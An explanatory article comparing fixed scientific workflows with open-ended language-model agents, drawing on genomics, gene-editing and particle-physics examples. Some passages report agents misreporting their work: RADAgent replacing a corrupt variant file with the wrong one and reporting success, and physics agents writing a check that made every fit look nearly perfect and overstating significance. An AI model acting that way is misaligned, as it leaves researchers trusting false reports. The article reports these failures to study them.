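# Fixed scientific workflows and open-ended AI agents: two ways to run scientific tools with a language model

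## What a scientific workflow is, and who decides the next step

A scientific workflow is a set of computing steps that turn raw data into a result, with the output of one step becoming the input of another. Most steps run a specialist tool, a program that does one scientific job, such as aligning DNA reads or fitting a spectrum. Deciding which tools run, in what order and with what inputs is usually called orchestration. For most of the history of scientific computing, people did this themselves, either by hand or by writing the order down in advance.

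Language models can now take over some of that work in two basic ways. In a fixed workflow, people write the steps and branches beforehand, and a language model may fill defined slots with a value, a label or a piece of text. An open-ended agent is a language model in a loop. It chooses a tool, receives the output, uses it to choose the next tool, and decides when to stop.

### An example: finding variants in a genome

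Suppose a lab wants to know where a patient's DNA differs from a standard human sequence. The most common sequencing machines don't read a chromosome from end to end. They produce a huge number of short fragments, called reads, and getting from reads to a list of differences takes four steps:

1. Align: a program such as BWA finds the place in a reference genome where each read fits best.
2. Sort: another program puts the aligned reads in order of position, so that all the reads covering one spot sit together.
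3. Call variants: a variant caller moves along the genome, compares the reads with the reference and infers what the patient carries at each position.
4. Filter: a last program throws out the calls that look like errors.

*Fifteen Years of the Genome Analysis Toolkit as the De Facto Standard* (Blazyte, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes variant calling as straightforward in principle but error-prone in practice. A mismatch may be a real variant or a sequencing error, and the result can depend on read quality, the number of reads covering each position and the choice of reference genome. GATK, the toolkit under review, contains 430 tools, so even the instruction "call the variants" leaves someone with choices to make.

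### What workflow systems did before language models

A short script handles all this for one patient, but it works badly for a thousand: a machine crashes on patient 612, somebody updates the aligner halfway through, and six months later nobody remembers which settings produced the published calls. Workflow systems handle these problems. Galaxy runs in a web browser, and its main public servers have over 650,000 registered users and run about 2 million jobs a month, according to Afgan, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) in *Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses*. Users of Snakemake and Nextflow write their workflows as text files in a small special-purpose language.

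Most of these systems work from a dependency graph, in which arrows show which step needs which output. Papers call it a DAG, for directed acyclic graph ("acyclic" because no chain of arrows leads back to where it started). *Sustainable data analysis with Snakemake* (Mölder, Jablonski and colleagues, 2025) explains how Snakemake builds the graph backwards from the requested file. The workflow developer writes rules, each stating which files it makes from which other files. When a user asks for the filtered calls of patient 7, Snakemake finds a rule that makes that file, then a rule that makes the unfiltered calls it needs, and so on until it reaches files that already exist. In the paper's timing test, building a graph of 90,000 jobs took only 37 seconds on a single processor core.

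The graph determines when each job can run. A job can start once all its inputs exist, so the alignments for patients 7 and 8 can run at the same time, while sorting waits for their output. If more jobs are ready than the machine can run at once, Snakemake chooses among them by solving a small optimisation problem. It favours high-priority jobs first, then the fullest use of the cores, then the early deletion of temporary files.

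Restarting after a failure works in much the same way. *Using prototyping to choose a bioinformatics workflow management system* (Jackson, Kavoussanakis and Wallace, 2021) uses the term re-entrancy for the ability to resume where a workflow stopped and re-run only the parts that a change affects. If the computer crashes after the sorting step, the alignments don't have to run again.

A new release of an aligner may place some reads differently, so Snakemake lets the workflow's author pin the software versions for each step. The author can either list the versions for the package manager Conda to install or use a container, which packages a tool with the system libraries it needs. Snakemake also records provenance, which is the inputs, versions, settings and steps that produced a result.

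One Snakemake feature shows how tight this bookkeeping can get. To avoid repeating work across projects, it can compute a fingerprint for a job before running it, using a hash function (a function that turns any data into a short string, such that different data practically never give the same string). In simplified form, for a job *j*:

*h*(*j*) = hash(settings, code, raw input files, software environment, *h* of every job that *j* depends on)

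Because the last term repeats the calculation for earlier jobs, the fingerprint of the filtered calls depends on the fingerprint of the unfiltered calls, and so on back to the reads. Changing one aligner setting therefore changes every later fingerprint. Mölder and colleagues say the scheme only works if the steps are deterministic. A step that downloads a file from an address whose contents may change would break it.

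Pérez-Rodríguez, Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Software engineering for reproducible pipeline development in bioinformatics*, point out that the engine in these systems has no information about whether a task expects raw reads or a sorted alignment file, so only the developer knows this unless it is documented. These systems also can't turn a research question into a workflow. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) aims to fill that gap with a language model.

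A third complaint is that the plan has to be complete before anything runs. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about workflow systems in general, and it seems a fair description of the default. But Snakemake also has checkpoints, which let a fixed workflow branch on its results. A user can write "run quality control, then continue only with samples that score above 90", and Snakemake works out the rest of the graph once the scores exist. People still have to write the branches beforehand, including the rule for choosing between them.

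### Models, tool calls, schemas and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, with some more likely than others, so the same request can get different answers. It can't run programs on its own.

To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model sees next. Model Context Protocol (2025), a published standard for connecting models to tools, gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to use.

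A schema is a machine-readable list of the names, types and allowed values of a tool's inputs. The aligner's schema might require a sample name, as text, and a reference genome, either GRCh37 or GRCh38 (two successive versions of the human reference). A program can check each request against the schema before anything runs and block those that don't fit. This check, called a schema gate, would block a request for a nonexistent "GRCh39", but not a request for GRCh37 in a project where every other sample used GRCh38.

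The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It supplies the tools, enforces limits and records what happens. Some papers call it a "scaffold". Osmani (2026), writing about coding agents in *Agent Harness Engineering*, also counts the prompts, the sandboxes (isolated places to run code) and the recovery paths as part of the harness, and treats the agent as the model plus all of this. According to *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026), older workflow systems lack several parts that a model needs, including structured checks on varying outputs, tracking of token costs and version control for prompts.

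### Two definitions and the range between them

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic proposed a distinction between workflows and agents. Their article, *Building effective agents*, defines workflows as systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Having a definition helped because, as Willison complained in a commentary with the same title, most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everybody else shares their meaning.

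The definitions mark the two ends of a range, and four versions of the variant example show what lies between them.

In the first version, people have written all four steps, and the model only reads the clinic's free-text notes and returns a sample name and a tissue type for the report. The same tools run in the same order whatever the model returns. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, calls this use of a model a computational stage.

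People could also write two routes through the calling and filtering steps, one for inherited variants and one for mutations in a tumour, and let the model pick the route from the notes. Anthropic calls this pattern routing and still classes it as a workflow, since the model can't invent a third route. But routing makes record-keeping harder. Alnasir argues that a log showing that step B followed step A is not enough to explain why B ran instead of C. That explanation also requires the model's version, its input and the rule that turned its output into a choice.

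In a third version, the model drafts the workflow and a conventional engine runs it. *CURATE* (2026) is a proof of concept in which several agents generate and assemble the steps, and the system also handles deployment and the sharing of checked components. Such a system works like an agent during drafting, when the model directs the process. Afterwards the graph is as fixed as in any other workflow, and a scientist can read it before any tool runs. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* gives the model a smaller role. The model only turns the question into a structured request, and ordinary code builds the graph from that request, so identical requests always give identical workflows.

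In the last version, the lab gives an agent the reads, a set of tools and a goal, such as finding variants that might explain this patient's anaemia. The agent chooses the steps as it works. It might align the reads, notice from the tool's report that one gene has hardly any coverage, look at that region more closely, try a second variant caller there, and stop when it judges the list good enough. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, and warns of higher costs and compounding errors. Developers often also set a hard limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

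Shin and colleagues describe the whole range in one notation. They treat a workflow as a state machine, which is always in one of a set of states *S* (aligning, sorting and so on) and moves between them by a rule δ. In a static workflow the rule is δ: *S* × Σ → *S*, so the current state and the incoming event or data (Σ) fully determine the next state. An adaptive workflow, such as one with a Snakemake checkpoint, also uses observations *O* made along the way, giving δ: *S* × Σ × *O* → *S*. At the far end, an operator Ω can rewrite the machine itself, including its states and goals. As a lab moves along this range, it loses the ability to check the system in advance, which goes from tractable at the static end to undecidable at the far end, meaning that no general procedure could do it. The scheme is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and most agents in use probably fall short of Ω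 because their harness fixes the tools and the limits.

### Deterministic, repeatable, correct, safe

Arguments about fixed workflows and agents often run together four properties that can come apart.

Determinism belongs to a single step: the same input always gives the same output. It's tempting to think that ordinary scientific software has this property and language models lack it, but plenty of ordinary software lacks it too. Baykal, Łabaj and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic reproducibility in the bioinformatics era*, note that some tools use random numbers by design. They also cite tests in which researchers shuffled the order of the reads in a file, which changes nothing biological. Tools that look for large rearrangements of the genome then gave sets of calls that differed by 3.5 to 25%. (A purist could say that a shuffled file is a different input. A biologist would call it the same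 data.)

A run as a whole is repeatable if the same data and tools give the same result again. Deterministic steps don't guarantee this if an outside database changes between runs. Containers don't guarantee it either, as Alnasir points out, because a container image does not identify the model weights, the random seed or the branch that the run took. A run can also be repeatable when one of its steps varies. For example, a model may word its reasons differently every time and still return "tumour" every time. How often that happens in practice has to be measured.

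Mölder and colleagues, who build a tool for reproducible analysis, acknowledge that getting the same figure on another machine shows that an analysis is technically sound but does not show whether the method was valid.

A blood-cancer study shows how much the two can differ. In *Failure to Detect Mutations in U2AF1*, Miller, Walker and colleagues (2022) sequenced bone marrow from 120 patients with known or suspected myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder in which close to 10% of patients normally carry a mutation in the gene *U2AF1*. They found one in only 2 of the 38 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Chance could easily explain that shortfall, but the gene's median coverage also looked wrong, at about 130 reads against 1,337 across everything they had sequenced. The cause was an error in the reference genome, GRCh38, which contains a false second copy of the stretch around *U2AF1* that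 is 99% identical to the real one. The aligner could not distinguish which copy a read came from, so it split the reads between the two and gave most of them a mapping quality of zero. Variant callers typically exclude or down-weight such reads.

Every program in the chain worked as intended, and running the chain again would have given the same wrong answer. The same error had already occurred elsewhere. The Genomic Data Commons, a large US cancer database, had realigned older leukaemia data to GRCh38 and run four different variant callers, but its files showed no *U2AF1* mutations in six patients in whom an earlier study had reported them. Five of the six samples had usable reads. Miller and colleagues ran another pipeline on the database's alignments for those five and also found no *U2AF1* mutations. They then blanked out the false copy in the reference, realigned the reads and ran the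 same pipeline, which found all five mutations. The four callers' agreement was weak evidence because all four used the same faulty alignments.

Variants can also be missed in genes other than *U2AF1*. *Association study of GBA1 variants with MSA based on comprehensive sequence analysis* describes one that an older sequencing method detected but short reads aligned to GRCh38 did not show. *FixItFelix* reports that 1.2 million bases of GRCh38 are falsely duplicated and another 8.04 million are in regions where the reference lacks copies it should have.

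A step's safety depends on what it does to the world, whether or not its result is correct. Shin and colleagues list irreplaceable samples, expensive equipment and irreversible experiments as constraints that set science apart from commercial automation. Purely computational steps can be unsafe too. Snakemake deletes any file the author has marked as temporary once the last job that needs it has finished. If nobody can regenerate that file, it is lost, even though the list of variants will still be correct. Uploading a patient's genome to a public archive without consent is harmful even if every variant call in it is accurate. An agent that makes wrong calls in an isolated copy of the data, with no network connection, does no harm until a doctor acts on its list.

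## How a fixed workflow uses a language model

In one simple example of a fixed workflow, a language model chooses between two prewritten variant-calling routes, one for inherited variants and one for mutations in a tumour.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the clinic sends a bone marrow sample with the note "68-year-old woman, unexplained anaemia, possible myelodysplastic syndrome, please look for acquired mutations". Code pastes the note into a ready-made prompt, together with a schema for the answer. The schema has three fields: a sample name, a tissue type from a fixed list, and a route, which must be either "inherited" or "tumour". The model returns a record with a value for each field.

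Code then validates the record against the schema. It can also check things that a schema can't express, such as whether the lab has a sample of that name. If the record fails, the code usually sends it back to the model with the error message for another try.

Failures are common enough that developers have to plan for them. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt and allowed up to three retries per record. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. In the most common failure, the model wrapped its answer in formatting marks that a strict parser rejects, and only 48% of those answers were valid after the marks were removed. Models also differed a lot. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 3.04 attempts to complete three records in a row, and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96. Many providers can now force a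 model's output to fit a schema as the model writes it, which prevents many of these failures, but the lab still has to check that the sample exists.

Once the record passes, code starts the variant caller for tumours without using the model. The code applies the version and settings that people chose for that route.

When the tool finishes, code tests its output. In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe such tests for a 16-step workflow that turns raw DNA reads into a panel of genetic markers, which they ran on 476 crayfish. Before a step, code counts the input files to work out how many outputs to expect. Afterwards, it checks that the output files exist, aren't empty and match that number. Some steps also have a threshold, such as requiring at least 95% of the reads to align to the reference genome.

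A written rule then selects the next step. In the clinic's workflow, it might be "filter the variants if the tests pass, otherwise rerun once, then stop and alert a bioinformatician". RADAgent mixes the two designs, because a model calls tools in a loop inside each step but doesn't make the final decision on whether the step succeeded. This mattered in 15 of 169 step executions, where the model reported failure or used up its allowance of tool calls even though valid output was already on disk.

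### Four kinds of slot

The route is a slot that holds a category. If the model picks the wrong one of the two allowed values, every later step still runs correctly, but for the wrong category. The same happens with a sample that fits neither category, unless the list of allowed values includes one such as "unclear" that sends the case to a person.

A slot can also hold a parameter, such as the minimum number of reads that must support a variant. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) proposes that a developer turn the researcher's method into a fixed tool and that the model only supply the tool's inputs. A range check can block impossible values. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) applies the idea to laboratory instruments. In its system, a rejected request never reaches the instrument, and the error message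 names the field and the limit. The paper calls this bounded execution rather than safety, which seems right because a value can be within its range and still be wrong for the sample.

Filter settings are especially risky, because a variant that a filter removes doesn't appear in later files. *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a design for agents that configure a sequencing pipeline, therefore keeps a ledger of every threshold, the reason for it and the number of variants it removed.

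Extracting a value from text is harder to check, because a wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) lists the typical errors for materials science: a lost decimal point, mixed-up units, a value that belongs to a comparison material, and occasionally a value that isn't in the source at all. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) describes a case in which a paper reported a speed of 594 m/s and the model returned 590, an error too small for any sensible range check to catch.

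Output that fits the schema can still contain many wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4's records fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference answers. The scoring is strict and gives no credit for "United States" where the answer is "American". In a manual audit reported in *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026), 94.2% of values were correct, but only 84.2% of the 120 records were correct in every part. Small error rates add up over a long record. If each field is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-field record is completely right only about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

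A fixed workflow benefits from giving the model less to do. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026), for example, the model copies the plotted values unchanged, and code does all the unit conversion.

Finally, a slot can hold prose, such as a draft report for the doctor. A schema can require a headline and a list of findings, but it can't stop the model from adding a claim that the results don't support. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested business versions of several of these tasks on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and scored the answers automatically. Among answers that had passed their schema, the scorer flagged 642 of 1,194 extracted records and 175 of 551 decisions about support requests, but only 9 of 737 summaries. I don't think the low figure for summaries should reassure a lab, because the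 scorer mostly checked for expected facts and forbidden terms, and a summary can mislead in other ways.

### The ResearchIntent system

The system in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* builds an entire workflow from one record that a language model fills in. It works with data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human genomes from 26 populations. A researcher might ask it to compare variants in the HLA region, a group of immune genes, between Europeans and Africans. The model turns the question into the record, called a ResearchIntent, which lists the populations, the chromosomes and the exact coordinates of the regions.

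To fill the record, the model reads "Skills", plain text documents that experts in the field write and correct. One maps "British" to the project's code GBR, and another gives the coordinates of the HLA region. The researcher then approves or corrects the plan. Next, code downloads the data, checks its size and the available processors, and generates the dependency graph. The researcher approves once more before the workflow runs.

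Identical records are guaranteed to produce identical workflows only on the same data and the same cluster, because the measurements also affect the graph. For the HLA region, the provisional plan split the work into 100 parallel jobs, and the system reduced this to 51 after measuring the data. The guarantee does not cover the step before the record, where a model can still turn the same question into two different records.

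The main test used 150 questions, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and a genomics specialist checked. A record counted as correct only if every field was right. The table shows the percentage of correct records for each model and set of Skills.

| Skills supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 39.3 | 27.4 |
| Vocabulary (populations, regions) | 80.0 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
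| Strategy (data sources, research topics) | 57.3 | 48.7 | 40.0 |
| All five documents | 83.3 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

Most of the gain came from the lookup tables, and the smallest model did worse with all five documents than with the vocabulary alone. With every Skill loaded, all three models correctly answered all 60 questions that used exact codes or common synonyms. Claude Opus 4.6 got 25 questions wrong. Four of these required it to infer the genes from a topic, such as the risk of breast cancer, and the other 21 were among the 60 questions that left out a detail or contained an invalid term.

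Failures at those points are a problem because code will build a working workflow from a wrong record. One of the trick questions asks about an "HBP gene". If a model read this as HBB, the sickle-cell gene, the record would be valid, and only the researcher could catch the mistake when asked to approve it.

The complete system ran three questions on a cluster, with Gemini 2.0 Flash filling in the records. It filled in every field correctly, and all 220 tasks finished. The model took under 15 seconds and cost under a tenth of a cent per question, while whole runs took between 10 and 145 minutes. Three runs show that the parts work together, but they are too few to estimate how often the system fails.

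Because the model only produces a record, it also doesn't have to write the workflow. In an earlier study by Alam and Roy, which the paper cites, GPT-4o got 93% of the structure of Galaxy workflows right when given examples, but none of the generated workflows ran without manual correction. *Reifying Research Logic* (2026) describes a system for linguists in which the model does more to assemble the workflow but likewise takes no part in running it.

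### CRISPR-GPT: written sequences and assembled ones

CRISPR-GPT is an assistant for gene editing, in which a short "guide" RNA steers an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. In *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide the work into 22 tasks, such as choosing the enzyme, designing the guide and planning how to get both into the cells. Each task is a state machine with written steps.

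In Meta mode, the system follows a predefined sequence of tasks for one of four types of experiment. In Auto mode, the user types a request, and the model selects and orders the tasks using a table of their descriptions and dependencies. Code then chains the tasks together and runs them. (A separate Q&A mode only answers questions.) Auto mode isn't an open-ended agent, because the model can't add or drop tasks in response to a result once the run has started. The first version, *CRISPR-GPT* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), had the same rule.

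In both modes, the model fills in slots. To choose a delivery method, it puts the user's cells or organism into one of seven categories, and experts have listed one to three methods for each. To find a guide, it fills in the arguments of four table operations, which select rows, restrict a range, sort, and keep the top few. The table contains guides that an established design tool computed beforehand, so the model never has to write a guide sequence. This is an advantage because Huang and colleagues found that the guide sequences in ChatGPT's confidently worded answers often matched no known part of the genome.

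On 50 planning requests with expert answers, the GPT-4o version of CRISPR-GPT scored above 0.99 for accuracy. Two researchers new to gene editing then used the system in the lab, and both succeeded on their first attempt. One disabled four genes in lung cancer cells with about 80% efficiency, and the other activated two genes in melanoma cells, with efficiencies of up to 56.5% and 90.2% respectively. There was no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much CRISPR-GPT helped beyond what a good written protocol would have done. Expert testers also found that the system struggled with complex requests and rare biological cases.

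### Counting the possible runs

Suppose a workflow has three category slots, with 2, 3 and 4 allowed values. The model's answers can combine in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways. If a run takes ten minutes, a lab can try all 24 on a standard sample in four hours.

An agent that chooses freely among ten tools at each of twelve steps has 10^12 possible sequences, even before counting the choice of arguments. Testing them all at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Most of the sequences make no sense, such as those that sort the alignments before making them, and a decent model would rarely try those. But nobody can list in advance the sequences it will try.

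The 24 tests cover the model's choices but not the data, so a branch that works on the standard sample may still fail on an unusual one. The number of tests needed also grows quickly, since twenty yes/no slots give 1,048,576 combinations. Even a ResearchIntent record has too many possible values to test them all. If a question can name any combination of the 26 populations, that one field has about 67 million possible values. Developers can still learn a lot by testing some of these values if the code treats every population the same way.

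Free text is much harder to test than a choice from a list. A line of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, has 27^100 possible values, or roughly 10^143. This matters less if the text goes into a report that a person reads at the end, because the same 24 sequences of tools are possible whatever the model writes. But if a later step uses the text as a search query or as part of another prompt, the text can change what happens next, and the lab can only test examples. A list is therefore better than free text wherever a list will do.

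### Where fixed workflows break

A fixed workflow can handle only the kinds of input its designers planned for. Bandara and colleagues give the example of GC content, the share of the letters G and C in the reads. An unusual distribution can indicate contamination in a whole-genome sample but be normal when the lab has sequenced only selected regions. A workflow with one threshold for both would reject good samples. Rigid checks can also be better at rejecting bad results than at recovering good ones. In the dark matter project, they rejected bad conversions on papers with unclear conventions but recovered only a few cases.

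Recovery rules have gaps too. When Guo and colleagues removed a file that RADAgent needed and left no backup, the system retried the step five times and never called its repair agent.

A fixed workflow can use only the methods that people have built into it. CRISPR-GPT's guide design mainly covers humans and mice. The ResearchIntent system serves one genetics workflow, and someone would have to build new Skills and a new generator for each additional field.

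Existing workflows also need upkeep. *Analyzing GitHub Issues and Pull Requests in nf-core Pipelines* (2026) examines nf-core, a community collection of workflows. It ranks managing updates and keeping workflows consistent with the collection's changing template as the second most frequent challenge. One user's run stopped because the system couldn't fetch a tool's container.

The hardest errors to deal with are those that pass every coded test. Guo and colleagues planted 87 faults in RADAgent's outputs, and the file checks caught only 39. The checks reliably caught empty and missing files but missed some files that had been cut off partway. Comparison with stored reference outputs caught all 12 files that were well formed but had wrong numbers, but a lab has such references only for data that someone has already analysed correctly. In another trial, with the file checks switched off, the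 system replaced a corrupt variant file with the wrong file and reported success.

A coded test only finds the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for. In the *U2AF1* case, a rule comparing the gene's coverage with the overall coverage would have flagged the problem, but few labs would have had a reason to write that rule before the error was discovered. Once a lab has written it, the workflow can apply it to every sample.

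## How an open-ended agent chooses and runs tools

An open-ended agent starts with a goal and a set of tools, but no written steps or branches.

### The loop

One run goes like this:

1. The harness gives the model the goal, the descriptions of the tools and the history of the run, which is empty at the start.
2. The model writes an action, which is either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If it is a final answer, the run ends.
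4. Otherwise the harness runs the tool and adds the call and its output to the history.
5. If the run has reached its limit, the harness stops it. If not, the loop returns to step 1.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, put this in symbols. The state at step *t* is *s*ₜ = (*P*, *h*ₜ), where *P* is the task and *h*ₜ is the history so far. The agent picks an action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), the tool returns an output, and the action and output both go into *h*ₜ₊₁. The policy π depends on the model and the harness. The model doesn't change during a run, so what the agent has found out can affect the next step only if it is in the history.

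Suppose an agent is looking for variants that might explain a patient's anaemia. It has aligned the reads and run a coverage tool, which reports the same low coverage of *U2AF1* as in the blood-cancer study. The agent might check the mapping qualities in that gene, find that most are zero, and search for known errors in the reference genome. But nothing in the loop makes the agent investigate an unexpected result, and it could just as well go on to filter the variants.

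In a long run, the history can also outgrow the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The harness then has to leave something out. The harnesses that Ríos-García and colleagues used cut older messages, except the model's own, to 100 characters each, which could easily remove the coverage figure. They also stopped every run after a fixed number of model calls, between 20 and 40 depending on the task.

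### When the agent can write its own code

A schema gate can check each of the few inputs that a variant caller accepts, but a tool that runs Python programs accepts any text, so the gate can check little more than whether the input is text. That text determines what the computer does, so the agent can take an effectively unlimited range of actions.

If the lab has no tool that counts the reads with a mapping quality of zero, the agent can write one in ten lines. It can also debug the program in the same loop, because an error message goes into the history like any other output. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026), for example, an agent writes, compiles, runs and debugs the analysis and simulation code while physicists supervise. But nobody has tested the new program before it runs, and it can compute the wrong thing without producing an error message.

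Both kinds of agent go back to 2023. ChemCrow gave a language model expert-designed chemistry tools. Coscientist combined a model with internet search, code execution and robotic lab equipment. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Coscientist with researching, designing and carrying out a chemical reaction autonomously.

### A case from particle physics

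*A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) describes data analysis in particle physics as, at its core, software engineering and logical inference, so this kind of analysis is a natural test for agents that write code. A physicist selects the collisions that may contain a process of interest, estimates how many of them come from other processes (the background), works out the uncertainties and fits a statistical model. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave all of these steps to agents.

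The agents worked on archived data and simulations from ALEPH and CMS, two experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory. ALEPH recorded electron-positron collisions, and CMS records collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had lists of required and forbidden software, a written account of how an analysis normally proceeds, and the conventions of the field. For the ALEPH analyses, they could also search a library of published papers.

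People set the seven phases of the work in advance: strategy, exploration, processing, expected results, a trial on a tenth of the data, a run on the full data, and documentation. Within those phases, the agents chose which collisions to keep, how to estimate the background, which uncertainties to include and which statistical method to use. Moreno and colleagues argue that most other agent systems in the field tie the agent too closely to a particular analysis. Their own system also constrains the agent, which can't skip a phase or start the next one until the previous one has passed review.

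A coordinating agent gave each job to a new agent that had no memory of earlier work and received only the files it needed, which kept each agent's history short. Other agents then reviewed the result. One judged the physics without access to the system's own rules, as an outside referee would. Another ran coded checks for impossible values, such as a negative number of collisions. The agent that ruled on the reviews could not downgrade the findings from these checks.

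The main human decision came just before the agents could look at the full data. Physicists normally practice blinding, which means hiding the data in the region where a signal should appear until they have settled their method, so that the results can't influence the method. The agents first used simulated data and then a random 10% of the real data from that region. The system then stopped, and a person could approve the analysis, ask for changes or end it.

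People also influenced the analyses before and after this point. Moreno and colleagues say that each prompt gave only the goal and the location of the data, but the full prompts contain more. The prompt for the CMS analysis, which looked for Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau particles, required a particular category of collisions, a simultaneous fit of all categories and a strict filter against muons that look like taus. It also set the size of one of the uncertainties. After the full data came in, people reviewed the results and asked for further work. It is fair to call the analyses largely autonomous, but a physicist made some of the choices that affect the answer before the agents began.

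The agents completed six analyses, each taking roughly ten hours. Moreno and colleagues compared nine of their results with published values, and eight were within two standard deviations. The table shows four of the nine. "Signal strength" is the observed rate of the Higgs decay divided by the rate that theory predicts, so it should be close to 1.

| Quantity | Agents | Published |
|---|---|---|
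| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 |
| Higgs-to-tau signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 |

Agreement within two standard deviations is easier to reach when the uncertainty is large. In all nine comparisons, the agents' uncertainty was about 3 to 22 times the published one, partly because the public data is often incomplete. Still, a signal strength of 1.20 ± 1.13 is barely enough to distinguish a normal Higgs boson from one that never decays into taus. The only clear disagreement was in the width of the Z boson, which was less than 2% too low. In their report, the agents attributed this to a correction that worked badly for collisions at some energies.

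In the Higgs analysis, the first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of only 0.34. The agents had measured one of the main backgrounds directly but hadn't connected that measurement to the fit, which used an arbitrary uncertainty of 35% instead. Once they connected it, the signal strength rose to 1.20. According to Moreno and colleagues, the agent found and corrected this itself. The correction seems well founded, but it came after unblinding and moved the result towards the expected value, which is the kind of change blinding is meant to guard against.

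An agent that writes its own code can also write faulty checks of its results. In this case, the agents wrote a test of how well their model fitted the data that wrongly made every fit look nearly perfect. They later replaced it with the standard test, which the main fit passed only narrowly.

One ALEPH analysis measured how sprays of particles split after electron–positron collisions, a measurement that nobody appears to have published before. Its first draft included the claim that the data ruled out the standard simulations "at high significance". The reviewing agents traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of the uncertainties and required a revision. Moreno and colleagues present the result as a candidate for others to check because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

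The most characteristic weakness they found was that agents often identified a problem correctly but didn't fix it. They ran each analysis only once, so they couldn't estimate a success rate. They then repeated the Higgs analysis once with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. Both results were compatible with the first, but Fable 5's best estimate was negative. Physicists have started to build tests for this kind of work, such as *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026). In an earlier test, Collider-Bench, agents try to reproduce published searches in simulation. Moreno and colleagues report that no agent reliably beat a baseline that involved a physicist.

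Some physicists want people involved throughout. Badea and Bossi (2026), in *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, argue that measurements need controlled reasoning and expert judgment, and that a plausible-looking result isn't enough. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an example of this supervised approach. The analysis was fixed before anyone compared its results with published ones, and the agent reproduced four published values to within about 2%. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines a scale from L0 (people only) to L4 (fully autonomous), on which a longer chain of automated steps doesn't raise a system's level. Both approaches probably belong at L2, because people still have to verify the output.

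### How errors add up over a long run

Suppose a run has 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the agent fixes none of its errors, the run succeeds 0.98^20 ≈ 67% of the time, the same rate as for the 20-field record in the previous section. If it fixes half of them, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 2% to 1% per step, and the run succeeds 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time.

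In general, if *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* is the share of errors that the agent repairs and *n* is the number of steps:

chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

The table gives the chance of success when each step has a 2% chance of error.

| Steps | No repair | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

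Repairing errors therefore matters more as runs get longer. At 100 steps, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors succeeds about six times as often as one that repairs none.

Errors compound in fixed workflows too, and the same formula applies. Each step may well have a lower error rate, because people have tested it. But a fixed workflow can only repair the errors for which somebody wrote both a test and a recovery rule. An agent can in principle repair an error that nobody foresaw, provided that it notices. (It can also "repair" something that was right, which the formula ignores.)

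The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. This is often untrue of real runs. If most errors occur in a few difficult runs, the other runs have fewer, and the overall success rate is higher than the formula predicts. But an early error can also make later ones more likely and harder to repair.

Ríos-García and colleagues describe a run of the second kind. While setting up a molecular simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file. After several error messages, the simulation failed again because it had lost atoms, and the agent blamed the heating rate. It proposed six hypotheses during the run and never revised any. More steps don't help much in a case like this, because the wrong belief stays in the history and shapes each new attempt.

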